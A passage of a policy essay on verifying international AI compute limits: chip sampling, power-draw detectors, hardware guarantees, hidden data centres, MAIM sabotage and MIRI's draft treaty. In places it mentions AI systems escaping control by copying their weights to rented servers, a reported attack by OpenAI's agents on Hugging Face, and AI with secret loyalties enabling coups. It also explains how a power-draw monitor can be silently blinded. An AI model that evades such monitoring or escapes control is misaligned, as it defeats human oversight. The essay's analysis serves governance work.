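The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips involved and hardly at all on the total, so sampling is practical for very large owners. But a training run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger stock, so finding it takes more checks. The forbidden run in the earlier example needed 1,600 chips. That is 1 percent of a company's 160,000 chips, so 300 checks are enough. It is only 0.16 percent of the million chips in the example as a whole, so inspectors who had to sample from all of them would need about 1,870 checks for the same confidence.

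Shavit also allows for chips that took part in a run but saved no snapshot. If chips save one every ten days on average, about 95 percent of those involved will have saved at least one after 30 days, and 300 checks then succeed about 94 percent of the time. Snapshots from before the run crossed the limit are not evidence of a violation, since the developer could have stopped there legally. The guarantee therefore covers only runs at least twice the size that inspectors are looking for.

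Shavit estimated the inspection effort needed worldwide for a stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would have to make about 232,000 chip checks a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

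Detecting a training run thirty days after it ends is too late under the condition for monitoring, D + R < B, because the developer could already have copied the model to places where nobody would find it. Shavit proposes sampling continuously and looking for runs that have used a fraction of the forbidden amount of compute. Searching for runs a tenth as large takes about ten times as many checks, so an early warning would require a few thousand inspectors unless machines did much of the checking.

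### What can go wrong

The last step, matching the snapshot to the record, is an unsolved research problem. Researchers have fooled an earlier method for proving who trained a model, and a government might be willing to use more computing power to forge a record than it used for the forbidden run. Small hardware errors also make every rerun come out slightly differently, so inspectors have to accept an approximate match. One advantage for inspectors is that the developer must commit to a record before knowing how they will test it.

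The same chips can also run climate models and other scientific work. In 2023 Shavit saw no straightforward way to automatically distinguish such work from training, and accepted that some chips would have to stay outside the scheme until someone found one. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. A skilled owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat almost any protection on it, so inspectors would look for physical damage rather than rely on reports sent over the internet.

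The scheme targets people who train dangerous models. An escaped AI that rented a few servers to run copies of itself would not be training anything above the limit, so inspectors would find no violation.

### Adding other sources of evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, avoid depending on one method. They describe six, which they call layers:

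- security features built into the chips
- taps on the cables between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- spying by national intelligence agencies

They think that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so a flaw in one would not ruin the system. If each layer had an even chance of catching a violation, and the chances were independent, all six would miss it one time in 64. In practice, the layers' failures would be linked. For example, a government that limited a secret project to a few loyal people would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews, and probably spying as well.

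*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) has since developed the cable taps into a more detailed design. A device on every link between a data centre and the outside world would store a hash of everything that passes. An auditor could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to produce the original data in a secure facility. By the same sampling formula, if the operator has misreported 0.1 percent of the records, 3,200 checks would find at least one of them about 96 percent of the time. A hidden training run could still take place inside the building, but its owner would struggle to get the resulting model out unnoticed. An AI would also struggle to copy itself elsewhere unnoticed, though an audit might discover the escape only weeks after it happened.

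The design also assumes that somebody watches the building for extra cables and transmitters. A demonstration device is expected to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, which is very little compared with the price of a large data centre.

### Detecting training from an electric current

Sensors have the most recent experimental support. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work (idling and answering users' requests), so that it would raise an alarm at anything else. In recordings from a separate day, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. This method improves on detectors that learn from examples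 of forbidden training. Kimpson notes that two such detectors were 97 and 98 percent accurate in ordinary tests, but that detection fell below 50 percent against some disguises they had not seen.

The test used only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and nobody adjusted the disguises to beat this detector. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to ignore alarms from single chips and look for many at once. That should be possible, since a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy together, but a careful violator would try to spread the work out.

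A more serious weakness is that the owner can spoil the reference recording. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, the detector completely stopped detecting one kind of hidden training. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would have had no sign of the failure. It also still detected undisguised training, so a simple test with a known example would not have revealed it. To prevent this, inspectors would have to control what ran on the chip while they made the recording.

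*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much hidden computation could fit within a given power reading. An upper limit on that amount would be useful even if the sensor could not identify the work, because a rule about compute depends on how much is used.

### Enforcing the rules inside the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions to and from the AI chip would pass through this second processor. It could then certify that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact number. If someone opened the case, the device would erase the secret keys it uses to sign such statements, and it could also permanently disable the chip.

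Used this way, the device only monitors. Its owner or a group of governments could also set it to enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run that exceeds the limit, or by disabling the chip if the owner fails to install an update every three months. Automatic enforcement reduces R, the time to respond, to almost nothing. It also brings the scheme close to absorbing, because the owner no longer fully controls the chip.

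One of these functions would help directly against a rogue AI. The device could encrypt a model so that it ran only on other approved devices. If an AI then copied its weights to a rented server, the copy would be useless unless the AI had first found a flaw in the device.

Petrie and colleagues admit that a worldwide system of this kind would have significant potential for abuse. They suggest requiring several major states to approve any change to the rules, or leaving out enforcement. A country that can make its own chips could still leave the system gradually by making chips without the device. The device's records would also not reveal intentions. They might show that an AI was searching a program for security flaws, but not whether someone meant to repair or exploit them.

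### What is ready now

Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology, and governments already spy on one another. Baker and colleagues expect that technical methods, on the chip or attached to it, can be evaded until researchers make substantial progress. Ansari reaches a similar conclusion after rating 20 hardware methods. Rough measurements of power use and cloud companies' billing records are available now. Counting operations on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then about four more years before enough chips had the feature. If chip companies started today, enough chips would have it between 2032 and 2034.

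Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs. But engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's own software, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. They would be more useful for domestic regulation of companies that have reason to cooperate.

Few people work on these problems, which also limits progress. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes them as a small group of engineers. Any of the technical methods could probably advance faster with more money and more attempts to break it, since the obstacles are mostly engineering and testing. Forged training records may be an exception, because nobody knows whether a cheap and reliable test for them exists.

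### Data centres nobody has declared

All of these methods apply to chips that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcer's task into three problems: stopping violations in monitored data centres, making sure new chips go only to such data centres, and finding hidden capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most attention had gone to the first problem.

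They consider the first two problems solvable in principle. If inspectors can't tell what a monitored data centre is doing, they can cut its power, and if they can't track new chips, governments can halt production at the few factories that make them. In both cases monitoring works because absorbing is available as a last resort. When they call the problem of new chips solvable, they assume much stricter tracking than current export controls provide.

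Smaller hidden data centres are harder to find. The table gives size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Its last column assumes the same speed per chip as the earlier examples.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible outside | Time to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling equipment that is unusual for so small a building | 29 days |
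| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 289 days |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Almost 8 years |

Satellite images are useful for finding data centres of about 10 MW or more. In the test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. The 1,600 chips in the earlier example would draw only about 1.6 MW, so a violator could complete the forbidden run in 180 days in a building that satellite monitoring would probably miss. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, the violator would need about 16,000 chips to finish in the same time, and satellite monitoring would have a good chance of detecting the building.

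Sales records and company documents can reveal chips that satellites miss. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is about 600 times as many as the forbidden run requires, although they are probably scattered among many owners. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI looked only for large data centres, and the ones it had located contained about 15 percent of the total.

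These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. A violator could generate electricity on site, disguise the cooling equipment or put the chips in a larger building that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that no method can fully rule out a concealed data centre of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Detection will get harder if the compute needed for dangerous AI keeps falling.

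The 10 MW figure comes from one study that used public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they did little work on concealment. They also acknowledge leaving out legal and commercial obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what happens after someone detects a violation. Even so, their ranking of the three problems is convincing, because inspectors can improve their checks on a known chip but may never learn that a hidden one exists.

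### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the Americans wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

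Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. Neither came from a calculation. If one of 100 unexplained tremors in a year were a test, three random inspections would have a 3 percent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 7 percent chance. Inspectors would have done better than that by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but no formula could determine how much better was enough. Each visit also gave the visitors a chance to spy.

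Daley takes his explanation from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who ask why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activity to know that the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a war. The conflict is worst where permitted and forbidden work share a building. Missile silos are fairly easy to count from a distance, but a fermentation tank can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who enters the plant to find out which may learn valuable trade secrets.

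AI data centres fall between the two. They are large and use a lot of electricity, but one cluster of chips may serve customers, researchers and the armed forces. An inspector who measured how busy the chips were could learn how fast a company runs its experiments, how reliable its equipment is and which sites do military work.

Daley argues that these difficulties make one another worse. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves its rival uncertain. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state then cite that uncertainty to demand stricter inspections, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI might make this worse, because it could infer more from the same data, including data that inspectors collected years earlier.

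His main remedy is to build systems that let the inspected side check exactly what information leaves. The network device that Cankaya and colleagues propose does something similar by splitting the light in the optical cable, so that the operator receives a copy of everything the inspectors receive. But no device can control what a rival infers by combining the results with satellite pictures, job advertisements and intercepted messages.

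The loop Daley describes is plausible, but it need not prevent every agreement. The missile inspections at Votkinsk, for example, survived the dispute over X-rays. The United States and the Soviet Union had a strong shared interest in keeping the INF Treaty. Daley assumes such an interest for AI but admits it may not exist if one side expects a lasting advantage from getting ahead.

He also starts with a modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare training runs above a certain size and let each other monitor them. Neither would have to stop its runs. The agreement would give each side warning, and a leak or a mistake would do less harm than under a strict limit. But the agreement would also do less to prevent a rogue AI.

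### Sabotage as a response

Inspectors can report a forbidden training run, but somebody else has to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for overwhelming power through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks on the training run, then attack the power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that states already have much of this ability, and that knowing this should discourage any state from making such a bid.

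MAIM is a form of monitoring that relies on spies for detection and saboteurs for the response. Its main attraction is that it needs no treaty, inspectors or Security Council vote. A state could act within hours of deciding to if its hackers were already inside the rival's systems. The most extreme response, bombing a data centre, is absorbing because the data centre can no longer train anything.

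Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone would notice, but under MAIM it has to act before the danger arrives, on evidence that may be wrong. Jason Ross Arnold objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals may be unable to see how close a project is to success. Counting chips and data centres can miss an advance in algorithms. A state could therefore act too late or attack a harmless project by mistake.

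Where to draw the line is also disputed. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about AI that improves itself with little human help. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that rivals would need to draw the line earlier, at activity they could observe while there was still time to act. This would lengthen B in the condition D + R < B. An earlier line would forbid more ordinary work, though, so states would have less reason to accept it.

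Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They replied that deterrence does not require perfect knowledge, because a government planning a secret project can't be sure that foreign spies will miss it. They also think the alternatives are worse. The first reply is somewhat persuasive, since large AI projects involve thousands of people and a lot of equipment. But it applies better to a state that fears being caught than to one that believes it is about to win.

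Sabotage would probably delay a project rather than end it. Engineers can restart a training run from a saved copy, repair the flaw that let the attackers in and move the work somewhere better protected, much as Iraq hid its nuclear programme after Israel bombed Osirak. Even a successful attack on a data centre would achieve little once the developer had copied the finished model elsewhere.

MAIM would also make inspections harder to negotiate, because governments would have good reason to keep the locations of their data centres secret. A state could use the doctrine as an excuse to attack a rival's ordinary industry. Like other threats, MAIM might restrain governments but probably not an AI that had already escaped.

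### What the 2026 proposals would let anyone check

In September 2026 leaders of AI companies called for development to slow down. In a poll from early October, cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast. But outsiders can see only when a company releases a model, not how quickly it is training the next one. A company that promised to slow down could therefore break its promise inside its own data centres, and its competitors would have reason to suspect that it had.

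Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies. Evaluators who worked there every day could learn about a training run while it was under way, compare the company's statements with its internal tests and talk to staff, which would shorten D considerably. The arrangement would resemble the permanent American presence at Votkinsk more than an occasional inspection. How much the evaluators could verify would depend on who chose them, which systems they could enter and whether they could publish what they found. OpenAI, for example, set the scope of the outside investigation into the July attack. Even evaluators with full access would see only their host's known projects, so they could not show that another company or country was slowing down too.

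The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed on less than that. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that the two presidents discussed AI guardrails earlier in the year but signed nothing. By September, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for their next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). After that meeting, Axios reported that the United States had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. When the presidents met again in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

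An incident channel would help in an emergency. Participants in all four of RAND's crisis exercises wanted a back channel to China, and a quick message saying "this is not ours" could prevent a mistaken attack. But each government would decide what to report, and the other could not check it. Neither would have to declare a training run, let in inspectors or reveal where its chips were.

If the two governments agreed to pause training now, they could not rely on the technical methods to enforce it. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, concludes that they would probably have to shut data centres down and use inspectors and satellites to confirm that the centres stayed off. David stresses that he is not an expert, but his conclusion fits Ansari's estimates. It is much easier to confirm that a building is drawing no power than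 to find out what 10,000 working chips are computing. Better verification would allow the data centres to reopen for permitted work, which would make a pause far less expensive and so easier to agree on.

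## A treaty to gather AI chips into supervised sites

Data centres would be easier to inspect if there were fewer of them and large groups of AI chips could not lawfully be kept anywhere else. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty on this principle. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The plan relies mainly on monitoring, because owners would keep their chips after moving them into supervised sites. It absorbs resources mostly where monitoring fails.

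### Which chips would have to move

Article V of the draft covers any set of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as a set if they share a building or a fast connection, or work together on one task. Each government would have to make sure every such set on its territory was in a site declared to the treaty's inspection agency, the Coalition Technical Body.

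Most data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are, with inspectors and tamper-proof equipment added. Owners of sets smaller than 1,000 would have to move their chips to a supervised site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could also offer to buy the chips.

The 16-chip limit is a compromise. Very few individuals own that many H100s, and a lower limit would be harder to enforce. Sixteen of them would take about two years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which the draft's ban begins. (Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic, which makes each chip about two and a half times as fast as in the earlier examples.)

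The memory limit would also restrict where a rogue AI could run. A model with five terabytes of weights would need about four times the memory allowed in an unsupervised set, so an escaped copy would have to find an illegal set or hide in a supervised site. A model smaller than about one terabyte could still run on a lawful unsupervised set.

The timetable is inconsistent. Article V gives governments 120 days to gather every set above the limit. But in an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to cover the largest data centres on the first day, sets above 1,000 by day 10 and sets above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for the rest. The smallest sets could therefore miss the treaty's deadline by more than a year.

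### What the sites could do

Under Article IV, anyone could do a training run below 10²² FLOP without permission. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to show the Technical Body all its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Larger runs would be illegal, as would using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

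MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would cost around a million dollars. Such a run would use slightly less computation than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, released in January 2025. The limit is deliberately low to leave a margin for uncertainty and better algorithms.

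People could keep using existing models. Article VII provides for inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic to check that the chips were running these models and not training new ones. One fairly simple method is to connect the chips with slow cables, since training needs much faster connections than answering users' requests. If the Technical Body could not be sure what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. Few verification tools are ready, so a treaty signed now would have to keep inspectors at the sites continuously or leave a great deal of hardware idle.

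Military and intelligence sites could get lighter inspections, with less access for foreigners. This might make the treaty acceptable to generals, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do it at one of those sites.

The checks would also do little about a rogue AI already running in a supervised site. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that detecting the training of a new AI is much easier than verifying that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous. In August 2025, they thought existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Models have improved greatly since then. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while running on computers that OpenAI controlled.

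### New chips and countries outside the treaty

Article VI would have inspectors track each new AI chip from the factory to a supervised site. A factory that they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition's leaders could also cap yearly production so that no country built up enough chips for a quick breakout. Members could usually buy chips from one another, but they would need the leaders' approval to buy chipmaking machines, because the machines could keep a country supplied with chips for years after it left the treaty. Countries outside the treaty normally could not buy chips or chipmaking machines.

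If a country or group tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would normally begin with sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, Article XII would let any member sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres without a prior vote. Members would agree not to treat this as aggression, but countries outside the treaty would not be bound by that agreement. The attacker would not have to prove the project's intent, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised work above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. The Atomic Development Authority's monopoly on uranium mines would similarly have removed the need to prove intent.

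A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to send its large sets of chips and its chipmaking machines abroad or disable them. Scher and colleagues note that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building bombs after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government that wanted its chips for forbidden training would be unlikely to give them up before leaving, so the withdrawal article depends on the threat of force in Article XII.

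| Article | Monitoring | Absorbing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IV: training | Inspectors approve and watch medium-sized runs | None |
| V: existing chips | Governments register large sets, and inspectors visit them | Smaller sets leave their owners' premises |
| VI: new chips | Inspectors track chips from the factory | Untracked factories stop; outsiders get no chips |
| VII: use of chips | Inspectors and instruments check the work | Owners switch off what inspectors cannot verify |
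| X: suspected sites | Inspectors get access within 24 hours | None |
| XII: violations | Members gather evidence | Members seize or destroy chips |
| XV: withdrawal | Inspectors certify what the country has left | The country gives up or disables its chips |

### Two governments with a veto

The United States and China would initially be the only members of the treaty's Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. The Council would have to approve any inspection of a suspected undeclared site and any finding that a member had broken the treaty, so either government could block an inspection on its own territory. This draft gives a veto to the two countries best able to build a forbidden AI, whereas Baruch wanted to abolish the veto in 1946 because it would protect violators.

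Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each government run its own verification effort, with access to everything the Technical Body collects. Each could also act under Article XII without the other's consent. If the two had a serious dispute, the treaty would therefore rely on spying and the threat of sabotage, much as MAIM does, although both would also have inspectors in the declared sites. This is probably realistic, since neither government is likely to join a treaty that lets others order inspections of its military bases.

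### Three other designs

Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only this draft would gather chips into supervised sites. Three others would also limit computation but enforce the limits differently.

*A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would prohibit superintelligence for about 20 years and channel all work on the most advanced AI through a single international project. This would end the race between companies and leave fewer places to guard. But it would not make the AI itself safer because, as Scher and colleagues argue, nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligent system, and an international body would not know either. They would consider a shared project only as one condition for eventually lifting their proposed ban.

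Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, would leave the chips where they are but require remote permission for them to run. His plan, in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, limits both the computation that goes into an AI and the speed at which it runs. A "governor", by default the company that sold the chips, would license a certain amount of computation at a time. If the governor withheld the next licence, the chips would stop. The version in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* would cover clusters of roughly 1,000 H100s or more. The United States would first pause on its own, and could lift the pause if other countries refused to follow. An international agency would later take over and adjust the limits.

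Aguirre also counts the computation used to prepare the training data. If a developer trained a small model on the output of a huge one, the huge model's computation would count too, which closes a loophole.

He thinks today's chips already have the features needed for a first version. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips could resist a determined government and think better security would take another two to five years to develop. Both views could be right, since companies are easier to restrain than states.

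The third design is the "Compute Pause Button", which Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). It would build limits into the chips, including a maximum amount of computation and restrictions on which other chips they could connect to. Governments would also keep a registry of chips, check buyers, and control exports and production. When a new model matched an older one's performance with less computation, an expert panel could lower the limit on computation. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready.

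Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits in the table. The last row assumes the same chip speed as the earlier examples.

| | Draft treaty | Pause Button | *A Narrow Path* | Aguirre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training banned above (FLOP) | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| Training monitored or licensed above (FLOP) | 10²² | Not set | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Computing speed banned above (FLOP per second) | Not set | Not set | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁰ |
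| Computing speed monitored or licensed above (FLOP per second) | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ (16 H100s) | Not set | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ |
| H100s needed to reach the training ban in 180 days | 160 | 1,600 | 160,000 | 160,000 |

The Pause Button's figure is less firm than the others. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a ban. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so he may have intended the stricter reading.

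The strictest and loosest limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Aguirre's higher limit would affect far fewer people, but he admits that limits on computation are crude and would probably not stop AI powerful enough to cause serious harm unless they were set quite low. He would rely on strict legal liability and safety rules for such systems.

### What 99 percent leaves outside

If a coalition gathered 99 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, 202,000 would remain outside. If each were an H100 running at the speed in the earlier examples, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three and a half hours, and one of 10²⁷ FLOP in 143 days.

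Gathering 99 percent of the chips would therefore not meet the condition for absorbing, U < V, under any of the four designs. To prevent a 180-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the coalition would have to gather more than 99.2 percent. For 10²⁴ FLOP, it would need 99.9992 percent, leaving about 160 chips outside.

The draft treaty could not meet that condition even if everyone obeyed it, because anyone may keep up to 16 H100s, and ten such sets would contain 160. Instead, it tries to keep the remaining 202,000 chips apart. They would make more than 12,000 lawful sets, which their owners could not legally link. The treaty's success then depends on how many chips someone could assemble unnoticed.

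Someone could probably assemble the 160 chips needed for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. They would fit in a couple of shipping containers and use about 0.16 MW, far too little for satellites to detect. But with 2025 algorithms, such a run would have produced a model less capable than some that anyone could already download. If the real danger begins at 10²⁷ FLOP, a violator would need 160,000 chips and about 160 MW, which would be very hard to hide.

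The low limit therefore provides a safety margin. A project would break the law long before it became dangerous, which would give the coalition more time to find and stop it. Nobody knows how large the margin is, and better algorithms would shrink it, so the draft also restricts research.

### What it would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, hurting industry and financial markets, giving up the American lead and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors. They do not estimate how large any of these harms would be.

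The paper's price for 16 H100s works out to about $31,000 per chip. At that price, the 20.2 million H100s involved would cost roughly $630 billion. The coalition would spend much less, since most owners would keep their chips. But if the US government took chips outright, the Constitution would require it to pay compensation.

Leaving chips idle would also be expensive, because they become outdated within a few years. If a $31,000 chip has a useful life of four years, its owner loses almost $8,000 for each year it sits idle. Leaving a million chips idle would waste nearly $8 billion a year, not counting the value of the work they would have done. Some supervised sites would have to expand before they could take in chips from elsewhere, and Scher and colleagues give no estimate for that either.

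The loss to users would depend on how much inspectors could verify. If they could verify enough for existing models to keep running, most people would notice little at first, though they would not get later improvements. If the coalition had to switch off most of the chips, companies that relied on AI would lose it almost at once.

Fewer and larger sites would also be more tempting targets. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that gathered chips are easier to disable, but they would be easier for an enemy or a terrorist to disable too. Governments would have to update their registers of chips and locations every 90 days, and a stolen copy would give attackers a list of targets. A thief who got into one site might reach many companies' models. But a few large sites are easier to guard than thousands of server rooms. The four plans' published figures don't show which effect would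 be larger.

### Who would control the compute

A government that controlled most of the world's AI chips might use them to take power for itself. People who want to seize power have usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals can stop them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that leaders could replace these soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the leaders. Developers could also build secret loyalties into AI systems, or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

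The last of these risks is greatest for a single international project like the one in *A Narrow Path*, because its staff would be the only people with access to the most advanced AI. Someone who seized a site under the draft treaty would get a lot of hardware but only older models, and would still have to train anything better. Under Aguirre's plan, whoever issued the licences could put a rival out of business without seizing anything. *Keep the Future Human* concedes that, within a country, the plan looks a lot like nationalising computation, but argues that this is much safer than a merger between governments and the leading AI companies.

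Scher and colleagues respond similarly to the worry about authoritarian abuse. They accept that governments could misuse central sites, monitoring and the tracking of researchers, but think the present course is far more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control it. This is a strong argument if such a system is likely soon, but it does not show that a treaty has to give two governments as much power as this one does.

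The American and Chinese governments could amend the treaty for all its members by agreeing between themselves. They would receive everything the Technical Body learned about other countries' data centres, and either could block a medium-sized training run anywhere. An American inspector could hold up a French company's project while approving an American competitor's. The Chinese inspector could retaliate against the American company, but the French government would have no vote. The two governments could also favour their allies when they approved sales of chipmaking machines or exemptions from the training limits.

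### Sharing the keys

Aguirre suggests dividing the governor's power among several parties. A chip could require signed permission from N of M key-holders to keep working, so any M − N + 1 of them could block its use. With five key-holders and three signatures required, three governments could collude to license a forbidden run, and three could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Requiring all five signatures would make a forbidden run much harder to arrange, but any one government could then shut down everyone's chips. The choice of key-holders matters as much as the number, since three close allies might vote together.

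The licences would also have to be short. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a government that seized a site with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, while the draft gives a member five days to answer a complaint. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 117 days, so licences that expired monthly could stop it, as long as the government could not break the locks on the chips.

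Scher and colleagues mention two stronger safeguards but leave them out of the treaty's text. American and Chinese officials could each install switches that would permanently disable the other country's chips. Neither government would then gain much by seizing its own sites. But a false alarm or a hacker could set off the switches, and in a crisis each side might be tempted to use its switch first.

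The coalition could also put important sites in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy the chips if their owner's government left the treaty. But the host would gain a lot of bargaining power, and a stronger country might take the site by force. It would also be hard to find hosts that both Washington and Beijing trusted and that had enough electricity.

Without these additions, most sites would stay in the countries where they are now, guarded by local police and soldiers. A government could expel the foreign inspectors, much as Iran has kept inspectors out, and use the chips as it liked. Article VII allows for remote switches as one possible remedy, but the Executive Council would control them. If the United States or China had seized the chips, it could veto the use of the switches.

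## If dangerous AI needs little compute

The treaty designs all assume that dangerous AI needs a lot of compute, but better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed. If that amount falls far enough, absorbing would mean taking ordinary computers from their owners, and monitoring would mean watching ordinary buildings and the people in them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has examined an extreme form of monitoring in which everyone in the world wears a camera.

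### Why the requirement falls

Over time, better model designs, training methods and data let developers get the same performance with less computation. In 2012, the program AlexNet won a well-known image-recognition contest. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 developers could match it with 44 times less computation. Chips also improved over those years, which multiplied the gain.

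Language models seem to be improving faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then fitted the formula

C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is the FLOP used to train it, k measures how much C rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. When b rises, a developer needs less compute to reach the same C. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

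That figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues could estimate k from only three families of models, all made by Meta, and the results ranged from no fall to a fiftyfold fall each year. They also assumed that algorithms improve at the same rate at every scale. If new methods help mainly in very large training runs, small hidden projects will gain less than the average suggests.

In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, credited rapid progress in algorithms. At the speed in the earlier examples, about 16,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 180 days. Two of the treaty designs set the threshold for a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times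 higher.

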